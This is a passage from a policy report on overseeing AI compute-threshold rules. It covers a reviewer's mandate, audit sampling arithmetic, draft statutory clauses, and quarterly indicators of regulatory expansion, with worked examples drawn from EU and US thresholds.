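### Compliance or necessity

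Legislators must then decide whether the reviewer should check only that officials and companies obey the rule, or also whether the rule is necessary and proportionate. Compliance is easier to measure, and compliance audits ended the FBI's use of exigent letters. But auditors checking compliance raised no objection to the bulk collection of telephone records, a program that a secret court had approved.

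A compute reviewer should therefore assess both necessity and proportionality. To assess necessity, the reviewer would consider whether the threshold still singles out models that might be dangerous, and whether regulators could get the same information from fewer customers. To assess proportionality, the reviewer would consider whether the information is worth the cost to companies and the loss of privacy. The law should also require the reviewer to check whether officials are using the powers for unrelated matters, as the Australian monitor must.

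A reviewer with such a broad mandate might ask for wider rules, as Jonathan Hall did in Britain. Forbidding these requests would be a mistake, because a threshold can miss dangerous models as well as catch harmless ones. But a reviewer who proposes an expansion should have to identify the newly covered companies and explain why a narrower change would not work. The reviewer should give this advice publicly and not help officials draft the new power, since he may later have to judge it. Someone else, such as a legislative committee with its own advisers, should assess the proposal.

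### Access to records and protection of secrets

The reviewer needs a legal right to read developers' reports, incident reports, licence applications and cloud customer records. The right should also cover a log of each time officials opened a customer's record or passed it to another agency, because the log would be the first place to show that records were being repurposed. Officials should have to hand over what the reviewer requests within a short deadline, perhaps ten working days. If they refuse, the reviewer should tell the legislature immediately.

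To check whether officials have misused a cloud customer's record, the reviewer needs to know who the customer is, what information the officials obtained and what they did with it. The reviewer seldom needs the customer's data or code, and should never hold a model's weights.

Cloud providers and developers may still object that a new office would give spies another target. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor would value a list of who rents large clusters, where the machines are and when the next big training run begins. The best protection is for the office not to make a second copy of the regulator's data. Britain's terrorism reviewer reads classified papers in a room at the Home Office, and a compute reviewer could similarly work on the regulator's secure system. Staff could select samples using code numbers and look up customers' names only for the records in the sample. They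 would still remember secrets and write notes, so they would need security clearance and the office would need regular security tests. Some risk would remain, but much less than if the office kept its own database.

Trade secrets also complicate publication. The FBI had the final say over what the public could read of the 2014 audit of its letters. Neither the companies nor the regulator should have that power here, since both may have something to hide. Companies could propose cuts, the reviewer could decide on them within two weeks, and a company that disagreed could go to court over specific passages while the rest of the report came out. Published totals can also reveal secrets. If only two developers trained a model above some level, either could subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's, so the reviewer should sometimes give a range.

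### How many records to check

A reviewer who checks a larger random sample of records is more likely to find misuse. Suppose officials have misused 2 percent of a large set of customer records, for example by searching them to help with an unrelated tax inquiry. If the reviewer picks 150 records at random, the chance that none of them were misused is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. The reviewer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one misused record.

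At a misuse rate of 0.5 percent, the same sample would have only a 53 percent chance of including a misused record. The reviewer would need about four times as many records to raise that chance back to 95 percent.

| Share of records misused | Chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 95 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 78 percent | 299 |
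| 0.5 percent | 53 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 14 percent | 2,995 |

A small office could audit a very large cloud provider, because the total number of records hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. But finding no misuse in a sample of 150 records shows only that the misuse rate is probably below about 2 percent. If the provider has 40,000 customers, officials could still have misused nearly 800 of their records.

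A reviewer who finds a problem also learns little about how common it is. If he found three misused records among the 150, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 5.7 percent. He would need a larger sample before telling the legislature that misuse was rare or widespread.

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every case of misuse he sees. If he misses half the cases, a true rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and his chance of finding anything falls to 78 percent. FBI inspectors missed violations this way when they checked National Security Letters. The reviewer should therefore have a second person recheck some of the records that appeared clean.

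A random sample can also miss misuse that is concentrated in one place. If the regulator has shared only a few hundred records with other agencies, the reviewer should examine all of them as well as the random sample. The reviewer should also ask those agencies what they have received, in case officials shared records informally.

Sampling is a poor way to check developers because there are so few of them. Suppose 12 companies report their training compute and one has understated it. A reviewer who checks three at random has a 25 percent chance of including that company, and checking six raises the chance to 50 percent. Checking 11 raises it to 92 percent, so a reviewer who wants 95 percent has to check all 12. A missed developer could also be the one training the most dangerous model.

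A full audit would recalculate each developer's total. The usual estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. At 35 percent, they would perform about 9.1 × 10^24, below the threshold. A reviewer who could not check the percentage against the machines' logs would have to accept the developer's figure.

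The reviewer could easily depend on the regulator's engineers for such work, and would then tend to repeat the regulator's mistakes. It should have at least a few engineers of its own, with a waiting period before they can move to the regulator or a frontier developer. It could also borrow specialists from universities for each audit.

Even a full audit of the reports would miss a developer that never filed one. The reviewer could look for such developers by comparing the reports with cloud providers' records of how much compute each customer used. This comparison would not find companies that train models in their own data centres, so the reviewer would also need records of large chip purchases.

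### Publication, replies and money

The law should set a publication date that ministers cannot postpone, since Hall's reports often came out late without one. American inspectors general have a stricter timetable for their twice-yearly reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency head must send the report to Congress within 30 days and make it public within 60, and may add comments but not change the text. A compute reviewer could follow the same timetable, and could also publish the report, with any secrets removed, if the minister or agency missed the deadline.

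The government should then have to answer each recommendation within a set time, perhaps 60 days. A deadline might have helped Bret Walker in Australia, but the idea is untested, and ministers could meet it with vague promises to consider a change. So each reply should say what will change and by what date, or why nothing will, and the next report should record whether the government did what it promised. American auditors already follow up on their recommendations like this.

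A reviewer's budget should not come from the regulator. Inspectors general in large American departments have separate budget accounts. The President's budget must show Congress how much they originally requested, along with any statement from them that the President's lower figure would seriously limit their work. Such an office can be cheap, as Australia's security monitor was. A compute reviewer would cost more because engineers are expensive, but the full audits would involve only about a dozen companies.

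### Four clauses

A law that created a compute reviewer would need four main clauses, which drafters would have to adapt to each country. The first clause states the purpose of the rule:

> This law exists to help the government find and reduce severe risks from the most capable AI models. Officials may use information they collect under it only for that purpose, unless the legislature passes a law that names another use.

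An export control would need a different purpose, such as keeping advanced computing power from foreign armed forces. The statement of purpose has to be narrow enough that some uses fall outside it. It should also cover all the information officials collect, unlike the narrower clause in the EU's 2026 amendments. If legislators change the purpose, the reviewer should still compare the rule with the original purpose as well as the new one, so that any expansion the amendment causes remains visible.

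The second clause requires an opinion before any expansion:

> The government must send its plan and evidence to the reviewer before it lowers a threshold, extends the rules to new customers, models or countries, weakens a safeguard, or adds a use for the records. The reviewer has 30 days to publish an opinion. In an emergency the government may act first, but the change ends after 90 days unless the legislature passes a law to keep it.

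The opinion would not bind anyone. The privacy board already had a duty to advise on proposals to enlarge a power, but a set date makes such advice harder to ignore. The timing also has an American precedent. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, GAO reports to Congress on each major federal rule within 15 days of receiving it, though the report mainly covers whether the agency followed the required procedures.

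The month's wait applies only to changes in the rule, so if a new model turned out to be dangerous, officials could still use their existing powers against its developer on the same day. If those powers were too weak, they could use the emergency provision. Ministers would then have to persuade the legislature within three months, and its members would already have the reviewer's opinion, so ministers would have less reason to call every change an emergency.

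The third clause provides for an early review:

> If any indicator listed in this law passes its limit, the reviewer must begin a review within two weeks and publish it within three months.

The indicators would be simple measures such as the number of companies the rule covers. An early review matters because frontier training compute has recently been growing by about 40 percent every three months. The reviewer, not the agency, should calculate the indicators, because an agency's own figures may be badly wrong, as the FBI's counts of National Security Letters were.

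The fourth clause sets out what happens if no review appears:

> If a review is more than 30 days late, the government may not widen the rule, and the regulator may not share customer records with other agencies, until the reviewer publishes it. If the reviewer's post is vacant, the national auditor must write the review.

Legislators may prefer to let the whole rule expire, since an expiry date gives a government that values the rule a strong reason to complete the review. But an expiry date would also give opponents of the rule a reason to obstruct the reviewer. A president who disliked compute reporting could dismiss the reviewer, wait for the deadline and let the rule lapse without a vote. A freeze avoids this because developers would still have to report their training runs. A freeze puts less pressure on a government that already has all the powers it wants, so the clause also stops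 the sharing of records.

Any company the rule covers should be able to sue to enforce the freeze. A large cloud provider whose customers' records were at stake would probably have the money and a reason to do so.

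## Indicators that a compute regime is expanding

An early-review clause needs a list of indicators, with limits, before the rule takes effect. Nine indicators would cover amendment, drift, repurposing and yield, which is what the regulator finds relative to the information it collects. The reviewer would calculate them every quarter, mostly from records the regulator already has.

| Route | Indicator | Formula | Source and holder | How it could mislead |
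|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Effect of each change to thresholds, definitions or covered activities | Companies covered under the new text minus companies covered under the old text, on the same day. A plus marks widening, a minus narrowing | Published laws, and the regulator's register of companies | A weaker safeguard may add no companies, so the reviewer has to mark it as widening by hand |
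| Drift | Covered developers | Number of corporate groups with at least one covered model | Developers' notices, held by the regulator | It misses developers that never report |
| Drift | Frontier share | Covered developers whose largest model used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run ÷ all covered developers | Developers' compute reports, held by the regulator | A developer with less compute may still build a dangerous model |
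| Drift | Ratio to threshold | Compute of the largest known training run ÷ threshold | The same reports, with public estimates as a check | It ignores compute spent on running models |
| Repurposing | Outside requests | Records that other agencies request each quarter | Access log, held by the regulator | Informal requests leave no entry |
| Repurposing | Off-purpose share | Records requested for a purpose the law does not name ÷ all records requested | Request forms stating the purpose, held by both agencies | A vague purpose such as "security" can cover almost anything |
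| Repurposing | Retention | Records held past their deletion date ÷ all records held | Database dates, held by every agency with a copy | Copying a record can restart the clock |
| Yield | Findings per report | Safety-relevant findings ÷ developers' reports × 100 | The regulator's case files | A rule that deters bad conduct may find little |
| Yield | Findings per customer check | Safety-relevant findings ÷ customer checks × 10,000 | Cloud providers count the checks, and the regulator holds the findings | One serious finding counts the same as one trivial finding |

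The frontier share depends on which developers count as being at the frontier. In *Data on AI Models*, the research institute Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. That works for a database but not for this indicator. Only ten models can qualify at once, so the share would fall as more developers joined, even if all of them were equally advanced. Setting the cut-off at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run avoids this problem.

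### How far the frontier has moved

EU legislators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. The largest known model at the time, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, or five times the threshold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's.

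The ratio is harder to estimate for late 2026, because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed about 10^27 operations for two of the year's largest models, based on the likely number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4's successors kept to that trend, the largest run would now be near 5 × 10^27. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the EU's ratio is about 100 or 500.

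10^25 operations is no longer a large amount of computation. The biggest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of its top speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in under five hours.

The number of models above the thresholds has also grown. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table compares their median forecasts with Epoch AI's list of known models. Brackets show the 90 percent ranges of the forecasts.

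| Training compute | Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Forecast, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

By mid-2025, the number of models above 10^25 had already passed the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year, but the number above 10^26 was still below its range. The list ends in mid-2025, so it cannot test the forecast for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts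 rely on the same database, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

Public counts of the models above a threshold also become less complete as the largest models move further past it. Epoch AI's forecast covers "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users. Of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, only 156 were notable. Models just above 10^25 will become equally obscure, and outsiders will then miss many of the developers that drift has brought under the rule.

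The EU's AI Office has been receiving information from developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the regulator has no independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers report.

### The frontier share of the EU's threshold

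A rough calculation from Epoch AI's list puts the frontier share at 100 percent for the end of 2023. The list then had four models above 10^25, from OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection, and all four had used at least a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute.

By mid-2025 the 33 models came from 12 developers. Only five of the 12 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had a model with at least a tenth of the compute of Grok-3, the largest on the list. The frontier share had fallen to 42 percent, or 33 percent without Meta, whose qualifying model was still in training. A trigger set at 50 percent would have started a review before the EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025.

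These figures are approximate. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some of the 12 developers may also not offer their models in the EU. The direction is still clear, and much of it follows from arithmetic. Every covered developer counts as being at the frontier while the largest run is less than ten times the threshold, so the share at the frontier can fall only after the ratio of the largest run to the threshold passes 10. This makes the ratio a useful early warning.

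The ratio can also stay flat while models improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. The ratio also does not measure growth in the use of models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If lawmakers responded by adding inference to the threshold, the reviewer should record that as a widening amendment and count the companies it brought in.

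### Marking amendments

France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

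Raising the threshold to 10^26 would count as narrowing. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, it would have cut the number of covered developers from 12 to two, Anthropic and xAI, so the reviewer would have recorded minus ten. The change might have released OpenAI and Google, since the list gave neither company a model with an estimate above 10^26, although eight of their models had no numerical estimate. This possibility shows that a narrower regime is not always better. A reviewer should name the companies that a change would add or release, because the total does not identify them.

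### A worked example

Suppose a country sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the rule initially covers ten developers, all at the frontier. Over the next three years, the largest run grows fivefold a year and the number of covered developers doubles each year, reaching 80, while the number at the frontier rises only to 12.

| Months since the start | Ratio to threshold | Covered developers | At the frontier | Frontier share |
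|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 50 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 15 | 75 | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| 18 | 112 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| 24 | 250 | 40 | 11 | 28% |
| 36 | 1,250 | 80 | 12 | 15% |

After three years, 68 of the 80 developers are outside the group lawmakers had in mind, although the text of the law has not changed.

Suppose the law requires a review when the frontier share falls below 50 percent. The quarterly reading at month 15 would trigger the review, and the reviewer would have to publish by about month 18, when the rule would cover 28 developers. If the same growth continued, the rule would cover 320 developers by the time of a British-style review after five years.

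The trigger gives legislators a report and a reason to decide, but does not itself change the threshold. They could raise the threshold to a tenth of the latest largest run, which would leave 11 developers under the rule at month 18. They could also keep all 28 and give the 17 behind the frontier lighter duties. Kumar and Manning describe similar choices and examine a threshold that moves with the largest run. They expected a threshold set at a tenth of that run to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady but exempt older models that might be as dangerous as ever.

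The 50 percent limit is a matter of judgement. When a rule covers only ten developers, one company can move the share by ten points, so a merger or a failed training run could set off a review. Requiring two low readings in a row would prevent some false alarms but would delay reviews by three months.

### Telling creep from justified growth

A rule may come to cover more companies because more companies have become dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If lawmakers were worried about what the leading models could do in the spring, they should probably worry about a follower that could do the same by autumn. A low frontier share is therefore a reason to investigate, but the reviewer needs other evidence before concluding that the growth is regulatory creep.

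The best evidence would be tests of the specific dangers that lawmakers cited, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The law should set a danger level at the start, and the reviewer should test models from the newly covered developers against it. In the invented example, suppose all 12 frontier developers have models above that level after three years. If 40 of the other 68 do too, then 52 of the 80 covered developers (65 percent) are building what the law was meant to control, and most of the growth is justified. If only four do, the share is 20 percent, and the rule mostly covers companies that pose little of the original danger.

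The number of safety-relevant findings per report can support or contradict the tests. Suppose the regulator makes ten such findings per 100 reports from frontier developers. If it makes eight per 100 reports from other developers, those reports are nearly as useful. If it makes one per 500 reports, legislators should ask why those other developers have to report.

Evidence of actual harm is also relevant but easy to misread. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. That counts against the most alarming predictions about ordinary cybercrime, but a poll would not detect preparations for a rare and very destructive attack. If defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers used, a danger can also shrink while models stay the same.

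A rule that has quietly expanded from a few leading laboratories to a whole industry has changed in kind by Koops's test, even if the expansion is justified. Legislators who want the broader rule should vote for it explicitly and give the regulator enough staff.

### Requests and yield

Repurposing should trigger a review at a much lower threshold than drift. A single request for a purpose the law does not name should be enough, because the first use can serve as a precedent for the next. The reviewer should count the records an agency asks for rather than its requests, because one request could cover thousands of cloud customers. A single record kept past its deletion date should also require an explanation, though it may only be a clerical mistake.

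A finding should count toward yield only if it led the regulator to order a change, open an investigation or warn someone about a danger. Its source also matters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office put extra questions to developers of models with systemic risk when it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. If most findings came through those channels, the routine reports would deserve less credit.

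Customer checks will probably have a low yield because most AI compute apparently goes to users other than the top frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI. If a cloud provider checked 40,000 customers and the regulator made four relevant findings, the yield would be one per 10,000, not far above the 0.4 terrorism arrests per 10,000 stops under section 44 in 2008/09. One of the four findings might still have prevented a disaster, so if the yield is low, the reviewer should ask whether checking only the largest customers would have found the same cases.

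### Gaming and baselines

Companies, regulators and ministers all have reasons to influence the figures. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a very capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. A developer that used them would drop out of the count even though its models were no safer. The reviewer should therefore test some models just below the threshold. Companies that want a higher threshold might report doubtful cases, because each extra developer behind the frontier lowers the share at the frontier.

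A regulator that wants to avoid a review could register new developers slowly, or describe a tax inquiry as a safety matter. It could also copy old records into a new database and count their age from the date of the copy. The reviewer would catch some of this by checking with other agencies, and dating every record from its first collection would expose the copying. Ministers may split a large change into small amendments, so the reviewer should add up the effects of all amendments since the law began.

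The easiest way to hide expansion is to start counting late. If the regulator in the invented example first counted developers after two years, it would report that their number had doubled from 40 to 80, when it had actually grown eightfold. The Commission's evaluation of the Data Retention Directive had a similar weakness.

Legislators should therefore publish the starting values with the law, listing the covered developers, the largest known training run, the danger level and the permitted uses of the data, along with the exact formula for each indicator. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any legal definition of frontier AI must be able to change over time, and so must the formulas. But when the reviewer changes a formula, the old and new versions should run side by side for at least a year, so that nobody mistakes a change in method for a real fall in the indicator. New York's RAISE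 Act takes effect in January 2027, so the state still has a few weeks to record its starting values.
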